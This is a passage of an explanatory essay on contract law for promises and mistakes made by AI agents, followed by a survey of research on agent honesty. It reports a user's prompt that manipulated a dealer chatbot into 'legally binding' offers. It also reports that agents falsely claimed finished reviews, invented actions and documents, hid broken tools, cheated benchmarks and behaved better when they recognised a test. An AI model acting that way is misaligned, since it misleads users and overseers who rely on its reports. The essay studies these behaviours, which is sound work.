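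Article 22 could be unfair to the shop, which may also have done nothing wrong. It received an ordinary order for a dishwasher and may already have delivered it. Sophia Tang, a law professor at Wuhan University, raised this concern at ELI's webinar. Dirk Staudenmayer of the European Commission warned that some of the rules might go too far and hold back innovation.

Consumers in the EU already have 14 days to withdraw from most online purchases, so the woman could return the dishwasher regardless of Article 22. The article would matter more for purchases without that right, such as concert tickets for a fixed date or made-to-measure curtains.

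American law offers a narrower release in section 10 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act. Suppose a customer types 1,000 napkins instead of 100 into a shop's ordering chatbot, and the chatbot gives her no chance to correct the order. She can cancel if, on discovering the error, she promptly tells the shop, takes reasonable steps to return the napkins and hasn't used or benefited from them. The shop can't exclude this right in its terms, but it can avoid such cancellations by showing customers a confirmation screen, as the drafters intended.

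This right covers only errors that an individual makes when dealing with someone else's electronic agent. If the customer's own assistant turned 100 napkins into 1,000, that would be a system error under the official comments, and the ordinary law of mistake would apply unless the parties had agreed on a procedure for detecting errors. The 1999 statute therefore gives this right to a customer who mistypes an order but not to one whose assistant makes the same error, even though the second customer had less chance to notice it.

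### When the other side should have noticed

Article 8 of the UN Model Law on Automated Contracting also considers the position of the other party. It releases someone from an automated act only if two conditions hold:

1. The person who would have to answer for the act could not reasonably have expected it.
2. The other party knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that this person did not expect it.

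If both hold, the other party can't rely on the act. The woman with the dishwasher would probably fail on the second condition, because an order for one dishwasher wouldn't have looked odd to the shop, whereas an order for 40 to a one-bedroom flat would have.

According to UNCITRAL's guide, a court should judge the first condition objectively, as of the time of the act, using factors such as the type of transaction and the usual practice in the trade. The article covers both faulty systems and systems that worked as designed but produced something unexpected, so it fits language models well. It doesn't cover a person's own typing errors.

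The florist whose agent offers a $60 bouquet for $6 might also fail the second condition, since a customer could mistake $6 for a promotional price. She would have a better case if the agent had asked for six cents. She could fail the first condition too, because anyone who deploys a language model should expect it to get some prices wrong, even if nobody could predict this price for this bouquet. If courts hold that expecting errors in general is enough to fail that condition, Article 8 will hardly ever release a deployer. The guide describes an unexpected act as one the party would not have agreed to, or would have agreed to only on fundamentally different terms, which suggests looking at the particular deal instead.

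The drafters had doubts about Article 8 and made it optional. They thought existing law could deal with unexpected acts and that a separate rule might interfere with it. Parties can also contract out of the article.

Businesses can write their own rule without waiting for a legislature. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026), in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)*, offer terms for companies whose systems trade with each other regularly. ELI is developing the terms with UNCITRAL but has not yet approved the draft of 28 May 2026. The draft lets the parties define an "unexpected outcome" as an act outside the limits in the contract, an act they could not reasonably have expected, or an act that deviates from the settings the system's user chose.

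Suppose a florist's buying agent orders 5,000 roses from a wholesaler instead of 500. If the contract or her settings cap orders at 500, the order is unexpected under the definition based on that contract or those settings. If nobody set a cap, she has to rely on what was reasonable to expect. The draft offers four options for what happens next.

| Option | Effect on the order for 5,000 roses |
|---|---|
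| A | The florist is not bound |
| B | She can object promptly, and the two businesses may then agree that the order doesn't bind her |
| C | She is not bound and must promptly say so, but she can choose to accept the order instead |
| D | She is not bound if she promptly says so, and is bound if she doesn't |

None of these options depends on what the wholesaler knew, so all except B give the florist more protection than Article 8 would. Under B, the wholesaler can refuse to release her. Options C and D protect her too much, because she can keep the roses if the market price has just risen and reject them if it has fallen. The only limit is how quickly she has to decide.

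### The trades at 250 times the market price

Where no special rule applies, a court has to use the ordinary law of mistake. Singapore's courts did so in a simple case in 2005, after a website priced laser printers at S$66 instead of S$3,854 and six buyers ordered 1,606 of them. The contracts were void because the buyers knew the price was an error.

In the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), by contrast, no human on either side knew about the deal when it happened. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, where B2C2 traded with automated software. On 13 April 2017, Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that placed most of the exchange's standing orders. The program stopped placing new orders, and over the next six days the old ones for trading ether against bitcoin ran out.

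On 19 April, because the market was thin, the exchange's software calculated that two customers who had borrowed ether might be unable to repay it. It automatically bought ether for them at the best price available, which by then was B2C2's. B2C2's program normally based its prices on other traders' orders. Its programmer, Maxime Boonen, had given it a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether so that it could keep running if there were too few orders.

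B2C2 sold about 309 ether for 3,092 bitcoin in 13 trades, at about 250 times the market rate of roughly 0.04 bitcoin per ether. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day. B2C2 sued, relying on an exchange term that made filled orders irreversible, and Quoine replied that the buyers had traded by mistake.

Under Singapore law, a contract is void if one side was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other side actually knew of the mistake. A court can also set a contract aside if the other side should have known of the mistake and behaved unconscionably, for example by exploiting it. Both rules depend on what somebody knew or should have known, so the judges had to decide whose knowledge counted.

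The majority assessed the knowledge of the programmer, Boonen. B2C2's software was deterministic, meaning the same input always produced the same output, so its actions could be traced to his choices. The judges considered what he knew from when he wrote the program until the trades took place, because otherwise a programmer could discover a mistake later and let the software go on exploiting it. They asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken buyer would ever accept the price, and whether he meant to take advantage of that mistake.

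The trial judge had found that Boonen chose the fallback price mainly to keep the program running, saw no real possibility of trades at that price, and learned of Quoine's fault only afterwards. The judge called the programming opportunistic but not sinister. The majority also held that the buyers were mistaken about how the exchange was working, not about a term of their contracts. The trades were therefore binding, and Quoine had broken its contract with B2C2 by reversing them.

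The fifth judge, Jonathan Mance, disagreed. He would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on seeing these prices, and he concluded that any such trader would have recognised a serious error at once. His approach seems fairer to the buyers. A company that leaves its software unattended is less likely to learn of a mistake, and under the majority's test that makes it more likely to keep the profit.

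The majority's test is also hard to apply to a language model. Its replies to the same request can vary, and no programmer chose the price that an agent generates in conversation. According to UNCITRAL's guide, the drafters of the Model Law discussed a rule for inferring a person's state of mind from how a system was designed and the circumstances in which someone used it, but they left the matter to judges. Article 8 is closer to Mance's approach because it includes what the other party should have known. The guide doesn't specify when they should have known it, which was a central difficulty in Quoine.

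### A car for one dollar

Some statements by agents bind nobody because no buyer could take them seriously. In December 2023, Chris Bakke, a technology entrepreneur, told the chatbot on a Chevrolet dealer's website in Watsonville, California, to agree with anything the customer said and to end every reply by calling it a legally binding offer. He then asked for a new Chevrolet Tahoe, which costs more than $50,000, and said his budget was one dollar. The chatbot agreed and called the offer legally binding. The dealer did not hand over a car, and no court ruled on the offer.

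A court could accept that the chatbot's words were the dealer's and still reject Bakke's claim, because an offer must be something a reasonable person would understand as a serious proposal. In 1999, a federal court in New York applied this test and ruled against a man who tried to claim a Harrier fighter jet from Pepsi after a commercial jokingly offered one for seven million Pepsi points. Bakke's claim is even weaker because he dictated the phrase about a binding offer himself, so it gave him no evidence of what the dealer intended.

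Most disputed offers will be much more plausible than the one-dollar car. A new Tahoe at $45,000 could be a clearance sale, while at $5,000 a buyer ought to ask whether the price is right. For prices in between, a court has to consider what the buyer knew about normal prices and whether the dealer had been advertising discounts. A customer could reasonably believe the buy-back offer that another dealer withdrew for being too good, so that dealer couldn't get out of it by comparing it to the one-dollar car.

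### "It cannot be done" and "I cannot do it"

A promise can be serious and still be impossible to keep from the start. American contract lawyers distinguish between "the thing cannot be done" and "I cannot do it". If a vase broke last week, nobody can deliver it intact. A florist with no van free this afternoon can't deliver a bouquet, but another florist could.

Being unable to keep a promise is ordinarily no excuse if someone else could have kept it. A florist who promises a delivery but has no van has to pay for the failure, because otherwise a business could promise more than it was able to do and owe nothing when it fell short. Most of the commitments that AI agents can't keep are of this kind. An agent that promises a 9 am reminder but has no scheduler is in the florist's position, since anyone with a phone could send one. If the promise is part of a contract, the deployer can't get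 out of it by showing that its agent had no way to keep it.

The law used to release people more readily from promises that nobody could have kept. Until 2002, German law treated a contract for something impossible as void, and English and Australian lawyers often assumed much the same about the sale of goods that no longer existed. The High Court of Australia took a different view in McRae v Commonwealth Disposals Commission (1951). The Commission, a government body, had sold the McRaes the wreck of an oil tanker for £285 and told them which reef it lay on. They equipped a salvage expedition, but there was no tanker and no reef of that name.

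The Commission argued that there was no contract because both sides had been mistaken. The court held that the Commission had promised that the tanker existed, and could not rely on a mistake it had caused by saying so without reasonable grounds. The McRaes recovered their £285 and the money they had wasted on the expedition, but not the profit they had hoped for, because nobody could value a tanker that did not exist.

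McRae is a useful precedent for cases where an agent invents something. If a shop's agent sells a customer a rare book that the agent made up, the shop can hardly argue that both sides were mistaken about the book, because its own agent caused the mistake.

German law now reaches a similar result. Under section 275 of the Civil Code, nobody has to perform a promise that is impossible for them or for everyone, but section 311a keeps the contract valid even if the obstacle existed from the beginning. The disappointed party can claim either damages in place of performance or the expenses they wasted. The promiser avoids liability only if they didn't know of the obstacle and weren't responsible for not knowing. A company whose agent promises to send an email but has no email tool would struggle to meet that test, since whoever set up the agent decided not to give it one.

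### Promises that the law forbids

Courts usually refuse to enforce an illegal promise. A judge who ordered a pharmacy to ship a prescription-only drug without a prescription would be ordering it to break the law. Awarding the customer the full value of the deal would also undermine the ban, by letting people profit from what it forbids. The refusal therefore protects the deployer even when its own agent proposed the illegal deal, which is hard on a customer who didn't know the deal was illegal.

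The customer may still get their money back. In Patel v Mirza (2016), a man paid an acquaintance £620,000 to bet on a bank's share price using inside information. The information never came and the acquaintance placed no bets, but he kept the money. The UK Supreme Court ordered him to return it. The judges considered the purpose of the ban on insider dealing, what other public policies were at stake and whether refusing the claim would be a disproportionate response to the illegality. Returning the money put both men back where they started, so it did nothing to encourage insider dealing.

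American law can go further for an innocent customer. According to the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, a summary of case law like the one on agency, a court may award damages for breach to someone who had a good excuse for not knowing the facts, or a minor regulation, if the other party had no such excuse. A business that uses an agent to sell regulated goods will rarely have a good excuse for not knowing the regulations.

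### The rules applied to three promises

On Thursday, a florist's agent takes $60 for a bouquet and promises to deliver it to an island by noon on Friday. The florist's courier only goes there on Mondays, but another company has a boat that sails every morning. The florist is liable because somebody else could have kept the promise, even though she could not. If the customer has to pay another shop $85 for a similar bouquet, the customer can claim back the $60 and the extra $25. Article 8 doesn't help the florist, because the customer had no reason to suspect that a florist would take an order it couldn't deliver.

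Now suppose a storm had closed the island's harbour on Wednesday, so nobody could have delivered flowers there on Friday. Under German law, the florist avoids paying damages only if she neither knew about the closure nor should have known. American courts would similarly consider whether she had reason to know and whether the failure was her fault. If the harbour had published a notice that her agent could have checked, she would probably have to pay damages. The customer gets her $60 back whether or not the florist owes damages.

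The second promise is a refund that a shop never authorised. Its agent tells a customer that she can have $90 back for shoes she bought 60 days ago, although the limit is 30 days. The shop can pay and the law doesn't forbid it, so the shop can't rely on impossibility or illegality. Article 8 is unlikely to help either. Shops do make exceptions, so the refund doesn't look like an obvious error unless someone had already told her about the limit or she had tricked the agent into agreeing.

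In a common-law country, the shop's better argument is that the customer gave nothing in return for the promise, so there was no contract. That argument weakens if the agent told her to send the shoes back and she did, or if she gave up a complaint about a defect in exchange for the money. Some courts will also enforce a promise without a contract if the person it was made to reasonably relied on it and would otherwise suffer an injustice. A customer who had already spent the $90 on another pair because of the promise might succeed.

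The third promise is unlawful. An online pharmacy's agent takes $80 for a prescription-only drug and promises to ship it without a prescription. The customer can't make the pharmacy send the drug. She should normally be able to recover the $80, especially if she didn't know she needed a prescription, but not the higher price of buying the drug illegally elsewhere. The onion contract that Claudius nearly made would also have been unlawful if the Onion Futures Act covered it.

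### Who can prevent the mistake more cheaply

Those who favour binding the deployer reply that it can usually prevent a mistake with less effort than its customers can. Suppose a florist's agent quotes 10,000 prices a year. If customers spent two minutes checking whether each price was genuine, they would spend about 333 hours in total. The florist could prevent the worst errors by spending an afternoon setting up ordinary software to block any quote far below the list price.

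This is a good argument against releasing deployers from errors that customers could not have noticed, but it is weaker when the customer did notice. Someone who sees a $60 bouquet for six cents can avoid a dispute by asking one question, which takes less effort than any software fix. Article 8 draws roughly this line by protecting the deployer only when the other side knew or should have known. If customers could hold shops to obvious errors, some would go looking for them, as Bakke did for fun.

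When the agent belongs to a consumer, the argument points to the agent's supplier instead. The woman whose assistant bought a dishwasher probably can't reprogram it, and the shop could not have known that the order was a mistake. The supplier could have prevented the mistake by requiring her approval for anything over $100. Busch suggests making such checks mandatory, with fresh confirmation from a human above a certain value or for certain kinds of product. Speakers at ELI's webinar also discussed whether suppliers are best placed to avoid these risks.

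ELI's rules include provisions on suppliers' liability to third parties, which could let the loss pass from the consumer to the shop and then to the supplier. However, Tang thinks some of the liability rules may be too heavy for suppliers. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) also suggests that if agents' mistakes harm customers often or severely enough, state attorneys general might investigate them as unfair or deceptive practices. Such investigations would help most with losses of a few dollars, which hardly anyone would take to court.

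## Whether better models stop making such promises

If stronger models stop promising what they can't do, a deployer could buy a better model instead of adding a checker, a record of promises or special training, and courts would have fewer promises to rule on. Otherwise, those measures become more important, because companies give stronger models longer jobs and more authority.

The evidence is mixed. One strong model rarely made promises it couldn't keep when users asked for something to happen later, but other strong models often reported long jobs as finished when their own records showed they weren't.

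### A strong model asked for reminders

Tang and colleagues also gave their 293 requests to GPT-6.1 Sol. With no tools and no facts about the runtime, it failed in 4.4% of replies, compared with 45.9% for the small models. In 81.6% of its replies, it declined or told the user how to get the result themselves. It never claimed an action that hadn't happened in any of its 5,860 replies across all the deployments.

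With a scheduler, it backed only 34.8% of its replies with a tool call, compared with 54.8% for the small models, although the scheduler could have served about two-thirds of the requests. It didn't wrongly refuse any of them, but mostly asked a question first, such as what time the user wanted the reminder. A user who has already put the phone away won't see the question and gets no reminder, but hasn't been falsely promised one.

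The paper's abstract says that promises without the necessary tool call remain "in every model". For GPT-6.1 Sol with a scheduler, 1.2% of promises lacked the call, with a margin of error from zero to 4%. Because that range includes zero, the fault may have disappeared in this model, at least for single requests.

There are several reasons for caution about the comparison with the small models:

- GPT-6.1 Sol was also the checker, so it graded its own replies. The people who tested the checker's accuracy labelled only the small models' replies.
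- It ran with a little reasoning and its default settings, while the small models had reasoning switched off.
- It comes from a different company than the small models, so its training may matter more than its size. Among the small models, the largest, Ministral, failed most often.

Tang and colleagues say that this is "not a controlled scaling study". Still, the difference is too large for grading errors to explain easily. Even if the checker had missed half of GPT-6.1 Sol's failures, its true failure rate would be below 9%.

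The strong model's failure rate also fell, from 4.4% to 1.7%, when the researchers stated the facts about the runtime. But a model that rarely makes empty promises may still fail to keep the promises it makes. In the simulated office chats, GPT-6.1 Sol usually dropped a promise when a colleague with no right to cancel it said to drop it.

### Long reviews that agents reported as complete

Overclaiming, or reporting more work as done than the agent's own record shows, is still common in strong models. In September, *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) tested twelve models for it with a benchmark called OverclaimBench.

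The benchmark has five file-review jobs: turning a software team's backlog into a planning brief, vetting a collection of mathematical proofs, auditing the security of a billing service, reviewing an infrastructure configuration, and deciding whether a payments service is ready to ship. Every job is feasible, since the tools work and the files fit in each model's context window. The agent is asked to report how it scoped the review, and nothing in the prompt pressures it to hide anything.

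Eight commercial models ran in their makers' command-line programs, and four open-weight models ran in Claude Code. Each model attempted each job 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews, leaving 1,140 runs.

Software measured coverage by searching each run's record for lines of text that appear in only one file. A file counted as touched if even one such line had reached the agent. Even by this generous standard, agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of runs.

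A language model, Claude Opus 4.8, then compared each agent's final report with the list of untouched files. Of the 774 incomplete reviews, agents described 409 as complete, did not mention the gap in 213, and admitted it in 152. Smyth and colleagues count both false claims and silence as misleading, so 80.4% of these reports were misleading.

These reports often hid defects. Each set of files contained between one and four planted defects. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of them, while agents that had touched every file missed 32%. Agents that admitted a gap missed 77%, but their users knew that somebody needed to look again.

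The results for two model families, each listed from weakest to strongest, show what changed as the models became more capable. The percentages for misleading reports include both reports that falsely claimed a complete review and reports that didn't mention gaps.

| Model | Reviews that touched every file | Misleading reports, all reviews | Misleading reports, incomplete reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
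| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25% | 62% | 83% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 36% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 40% | 75% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 22% | 75% | 96% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 18% | 74% | 90% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41% | 56% | 95% |

The strongest model in each family misled its user less often than the weakest, mainly because it finished more reviews. Among incomplete reviews, however, Smyth and colleagues found no effect of capability on whether the report was misleading. GPT-5.6-sol disclosed a gap in only three of its 59 incomplete reviews. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, disclosed one in 21 of 60, a better record than Fable 5's.

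Completing more of the work didn't make agents more candid about what they left undone. In another 1,200 runs, the researchers either required or prohibited subagents, which are extra agents that the main agent launches to handle part of a job. Requiring them increased the share of reviews that touched every file. But 83% to 100% of the reviews that were still incomplete were misleading, depending on the model.

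Smyth and colleagues deliberately made the jobs hard. They used large, interconnected sets of files partly because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behavior, so the 80.4% figure shouldn't be applied to agents' work in general. They also developed the jobs mainly by testing Claude Opus, which could have biased the results against it, though Opus 5 had the lowest rate of misleading reports among incomplete reviews.

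### What agents report in real projects

A November study, *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026), examined ordinary work instead of prepared tests. It drew a random sample from a collection of conversations between developers and coding agents, and checked 435 work reports against the record of what each agent had done. Of these reports, 162 (37%) contained at least one false or unsupported claim about the agent's own work, and 100 contained two or more.

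The researchers separately classified 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. In 69%, the agent had overstated what its work achieved, though it had often done some real work. In one case, an agent merged changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result to the wrong repository and reported "Done." In another, an agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for the program it was meant to work with, then told the user that the plugin should start normally, but it hung when the user next tried it. Sorting out such a problem took an average of 4.3 more user messages and nearly 13 minutes of recorded agent time.

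The sample comes from developers who agreed to publish their logs, and the 37% figure combines all the agents they used, so it can't show whether stronger models do better. Yang and colleagues took their challenged claims from an earlier analysis, which they say found that inaccurate self-reports made up a growing share of the problems developers had with agents. This could be because agents were making more false reports or because their other faults were becoming rarer.

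Agents have more to misreport when their jobs are harder. *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested whether coding agents could build other agents from a customer's written requirements. Agents built from scratch that scored at least 90 out of 100 on the example cases averaged 9.9 on cases the builder hadn't seen. Some builders, and some of the agents they built, claimed to have completed work, but their own records contradicted this. A company that has a coding agent build its customer-service agent could therefore get false assurances from both.

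Better models also make better checkers, although they still benefit from a structured procedure. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the full record of each job and asked it to find unfaithful claims in the report, and it found 60% of them. When they had it follow a procedure based on their categories of error, it found 87%, and a smaller proportion of the claims it flagged were false alarms.

### Why both results can be true

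The 4.4% figure is a share of all replies, while the 80.4% figure is a share of only the reviews that had already fallen short. A fairer comparison is the 55% of all OverclaimBench reviews that ended in a misleading report, which is still far higher than GPT-6.1 Sol's rate on the reminder requests.

The situations also differ. An agent with no tools can decline a reminder request in one sentence and lose nothing, but an agent that has read 30 of 40 files has a harder choice. It can read the other ten, admit that it stopped early, or falsely claim in a few words that it finished.

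Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may favor the false claim. If a grader sees only the final report, a convincing claim of full coverage may score higher than an honest admission of a gap. Longer, more tedious jobs take more effort to do, but no more effort to claim as done. The researchers didn't test this explanation, but they point out that OpenAI has blamed false claims by an earlier model, o3, on graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful.

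OpenAI tried to correct this by training o3 on impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting failure. The three GPT-5.6 models came out after that work, and 93.6% of their incomplete reviews were still misleading. Perhaps training a model to admit that a task is impossible doesn't teach it to admit that it stopped halfway through a possible one. If so, the training has to cover long, feasible tasks as well.

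The two tests have no models in common. GPT-6.1 Sol is newer than the GPT models in OverclaimBench, so some of the difference could come from progress between versions. Checking this would require running GPT-6.1 Sol on the file reviews.

Tang and colleagues' result is the more direct evidence about promises for the future, but it covers only promises made in a single reply. OverclaimBench and the study of real projects measure statements about work already done. They are relevant to promises such as "I'll check all 200 invoices" when an agent stops early and hides this with a false report. They provide little evidence about whether an agent without a scheduler will offer a reminder.

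Neither kind of test covers an agent that promises a report for tomorrow, runs again on time, reads half of the material and calls the report complete. The promise was possible and the scheduler worked, so Tang and colleagues' checker would have approved the original reply, even though the customer would not get what the agent promised.

### What is known about the newest models

Newer models have replaced most of the ones in these tests. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, and OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) eight days later. A system card describes a developer's safety tests of a new model. The GPT-6.2 card has a section on "Blocker Deception". OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from September, includes tests called "Coding Deception" and "Broken Search Tool" under the heading of avoiding deceptive interactions with users.

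Models show signs of improvement. OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks and found that GPT-6 Astra drew about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behavior as GPT-5.6 Sol. But those flags cover many kinds of behavior, so false claims of completion could have fallen by a different amount.

The vendor blog Digital Applied (2026), quoting the Fable 5 system card, reports a much larger improvement for Anthropic's models. Fable 5 wrote dishonest summaries of its coding work in 4.6% of cases, compared with 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6. Yet in OverclaimBench, Fable 5 gave a misleading report in 40% of all reviews. Both figures can be right because the tests use different tasks and definitions, but a deployer who relied on the 4.6% would greatly underestimate how often Fable 5 gives misleading reports on file reviews.

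Honesty doesn't rise steadily with each release either. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is "less honest under pressure than recent Claude models", because it is more likely to state a known falsehood when its system prompt calls for one. The deployer writes that prompt. If a florist's prompt tells the agent to guarantee delivery by noon whatever the courier says, such a model may be more likely to comply than its predecessors.

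Fable 5.2 is a good test of whether capability alone is enough to stop such promises. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the new models formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), posted two days after the release, peralice reported that Fable 5.2 took forbidden shortcuts in about 10% of runs on a benchmark for cheating, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5. But in some of those runs it misdescribed its solution, stating numbers that differed from the ones in its code. peralice's impression was that Fable 5.2 lies and overclaims about as much as Opus 5.5, though peralice calls the findings very tentative.

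The same experiments suggest that a model may behave better when it recognizes a test, and so look more honest in a system card than it is at work. In one task where Fable 5.2 often cheated, peralice added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark that measures agents' behavior. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%.

In its safety audits, Anthropic examines the model's internal activity for signs that it is treating the situation as a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic found signs in 43% of audit transcripts that Mythos 5.2 did this and let it affect a real choice, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that the system card gives almost no estimate of how much the model's behavior changed as a result. A low rate of false claims in such an audit is therefore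 weaker evidence that Mythos 5.2 rarely makes them in real use than it would have been for an older model.

### A test that would settle the question

A better test would run several generations of one model family for weeks in the same deployments, such as a shop's support desk. The agents would use real schedulers, couriers and ticket queues, which sometimes reject a request or lose a connection. Permissions would change during the test. For example, the shop might lower its refund limit on a Wednesday, after the agent had promised a larger refund for Friday. Greater capability doesn't give an agent information it never received, so the test should record what information each agent had when it made a promise.

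The researchers would log every promise and later record whether the agent could have kept it, whether it did, and, if it failed, whether it told the customer before the customer asked. They would also count unnecessary refusals and questions. Yang and colleagues recommend scoring the work and the report separately, so that an agent gets no credit for an honest-sounding report that leaves out real progress. People who don't know which model wrote a reply should check at least a sample of the grades, and no model should grade itself.

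The result could depend on which jobs the test uses. If every model gets the same jobs, stronger models will finish more of them and have fewer failures to hide, as in OverclaimBench. But deployers tend to give stronger models harder work, so the test should include a second set of jobs, adjusted so that each model can finish only about half. If the share of failures that agents hide falls on both sets with each generation, better models are correcting the problem. If misleading reports become rarer only on the fixed set, customers may get about as many false assurances as before, on harder jobs.

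## Whether agents know that they cannot keep the promise

A deployer whose agent promises reminders it can't send needs to know why before choosing a fix. The agent may not know that it can't send them, in which case telling it would help. It may be repeating what human staff say, because it learned to write from people who usually could send reminders. Or its training may have rewarded replies that please users, and "I'll remind you" pleases them more than "I can't".

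| Explanation | What it predicts | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Promises stop once the agent has the facts; until then it also declines things it can do | Information about its tools and runtime |
| Imitation of human staff | Promises follow the role the agent plays, and include details that fit only a person | Retraining on examples in which the speaker is software that stops after its turn |
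| Training to please | Promises continue after the agent has the facts, and mistakes favor what the user wants to hear | Rewarding what the agent did as well as what it wrote |

More than one of these may apply to a single reply. Whether language models have beliefs is disputed, so "know" is used in a modest sense here. A false statement alone is not evidence that the agent knew better. There is some evidence if the correct information was in the text the model was working from, and stronger evidence if the model states the limit in its reasoning and then ignores it in the reply. Smyth and colleagues avoid the question by defining overclaiming in a way that requires no inference about intent.

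### Agents that had the facts

Missing information can't be the whole cause. Small models without tools still failed in 25% of replies after Tang and colleagues had told them plainly that they couldn't act later, and Claudius promised to deliver goods while wearing a blazer although its system prompt described it as a digital agent. The memory deployment is a clearer case. The generic assistants had a tool for saving notes, but in 10.4% of replies they claimed to have saved a preference when they hadn't called the tool. They had the information they needed to avoid the false claim, because they could see the tool's description and the record of their own turn.

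An agent can have the information and still not draw the right conclusion from it. Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, tested this by making ordinary tasks impossible. They ran three strong models on tasks from four existing benchmarks, then removed the tools that every successful run had used, which produced 1,036 tasks. People checked 283 of them and agreed that over 94% were impossible. Nine models then had to judge, before starting, whether they could do each task with the remaining tools, and answer "STOP" if they couldn't.

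On average, GPT-5.5 wrongly went ahead with 23.5% of the impossible tasks, and Qwen3.5-9B with 73.9%. Most models did worst on the tasks that simulate airline and retail customer service. DeepSeek-V4-Flash went ahead with 99.1% of them.

No customer was hoping to hear that these tasks were possible, so a tendency to please is a less natural explanation, though a trained habit of attempting everything could have the same effect. Letting the models reason first helped, and dividing the work between a planner and an executor cut the average rate from 54.6% to 17.5%. Neither change gives the model new facts, which suggests that a deployer may get more from adding a separate step to check the tools than from describing them at greater length. Some models that went ahead without the missing tools still produced correct answers, but Cheng and colleagues suspect that these models had learned the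 benchmarks' answers in training.

The direction of an agent's mistakes also helps show whether it knows that it cannot keep a promise. An agent that doesn't know its limits should sometimes promise too much and sometimes too little. Qwen did both when Tang and colleagues gave it a scheduler. Llama hardly ever refused a request it could have carried out, so nearly all of its mistakes were promises of too much, which the user would have liked to hear. Different models may therefore need different remedies, even in the same deployment.

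### Claims that only a person could make

According to a summary on the programming website SegmentFault, the research lab Transluce tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 in 2025 and found that it often claimed to have done things that were impossible for it, such as running code without a tool for it. In one conversation, o3 claimed it had run a program outside ChatGPT, on a 2021 MacBook Pro, and copied the numbers into its answer. In another, a user asked for a random prime number, and o3 invented the steps it said it had taken, then made excuses for its errors. Transluce found similar behavior in the older models o1 and o3-mini.

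The laptop story makes more sense as imitation than as an attempt to please, because most users would have been just as happy with the numbers alone. A programmer who reports a timing has usually run the code on his own computer, and o3 supplied the details such a person would give. Imitation would also explain Claudius's blazer and red tie. But a detailed story can make a number more believable, so training that rewarded convincing answers might also have produced the laptop story.

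Transluce considered several causes of o3's false claims, including training that rewards only correct outcomes. It also pointed out that the software discarded o3's hidden reasoning after each turn, so o3 had no record of how it had reached an earlier answer. If a user asked, an honest reply would have been that it couldn't tell. The missing record could explain some of the false accounts o3 gave when questioned, but not a false claim in its first reply. The study is now mainly of historical interest, since GPT-6.1 Sol made no false action claims in Tang and colleagues' tests.

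Comparing the two roles tests imitation more directly. The support agents often promised that a colleague would act, which the generic assistants almost never did, so the role clearly affected the wording. But with basic tools, the support agents failed less often, in 18.3% of replies compared with 32.8% for the generic assistants. This is only weak evidence against imitation, because human support staff also often tell customers to fill in a form or call another number.

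### Agreeing to an instruction and ignoring it

Shin (2026), in *The Compliance Gap*, studied promises about how an agent would do a job. In the main experiment, a user asked for a review of 50 files, and the agent could read them one at a time or in a batch. A typical agent replied "Yes, I will read each file individually" and then made a single batch call. Under the default wording, none of the six models followed the promised procedure in any of 60 sessions. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to read the files individually in all ten of its sessions, then batched them every time.

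The 0% figure needs careful interpretation because Shin describes the default wording as simply "check these files". When the prompt included "do NOT batch read", four of the six models complied in 90% to 100% of cases, although GPT-4o stayed at zero and Llama 3.3 at 10%. A single correction during the session also fixed the behavior in all 30 sessions where Shin tried it. The models could evidently do what they had promised, so ignorance of their abilities doesn't explain the failure.

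Shin blames training in which graders see the reply but not the tool calls. Such graders would struggle to reward the honest agent. Nine people who read only the replies did not, by majority vote, identify any of the 15 sessions in which the agent had complied. The differences between tasks also fit this explanation. Agents recorded a reason for each decision in 97% of sessions when asked to, but they found and masked personal data before analysing a file in only 4%, although that task offered no batch tool as a shortcut.

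Shin never compared training in which graders see the tool calls with training in which they don't. The only training experiment was a small pilot that fine-tuned two small models, which then chose the right tool more often but were no better at completing the whole procedure. The differences between tasks may also have a simpler cause, since giving a reason for a decision may take less work than masking a file. Shin also offers a theorem about training in which the reward depends only on the model's text, while the user's benefit depends on its behavior. Even when a model earns the highest possible reward, another may earn the same reward and benefit the user more. This shows that such training doesn't penalize an agent for saying one thing and doing another. Shin concludes that the training causes this mismatch, but the theorem doesn't show that. It also doesn't apply to training that checks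 actions, for instance by running the agent's code.

### Agents that hid a failure

The agents in Shin's study could have kept their word, but *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gave 11 models 200 tasks that they could not complete as asked. The file-reading tool might be broken, the file might not contain the answer, or the user might ask for a document that didn't exist. Nothing in the instructions encouraged the agents to lie, and an honest agent only had to report the problem.

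When the file reader was broken, agents answered without mentioning the failure in an average of 62.5% of tasks. GPT-4.1 did so in 27.5% and Kimi-K2 in 97.5%. When the user asked for a document that didn't exist, agents wrote one in 45% of tasks and saved it as if they had downloaded it. The 45% doesn't include files that contained any hint that they were invented.

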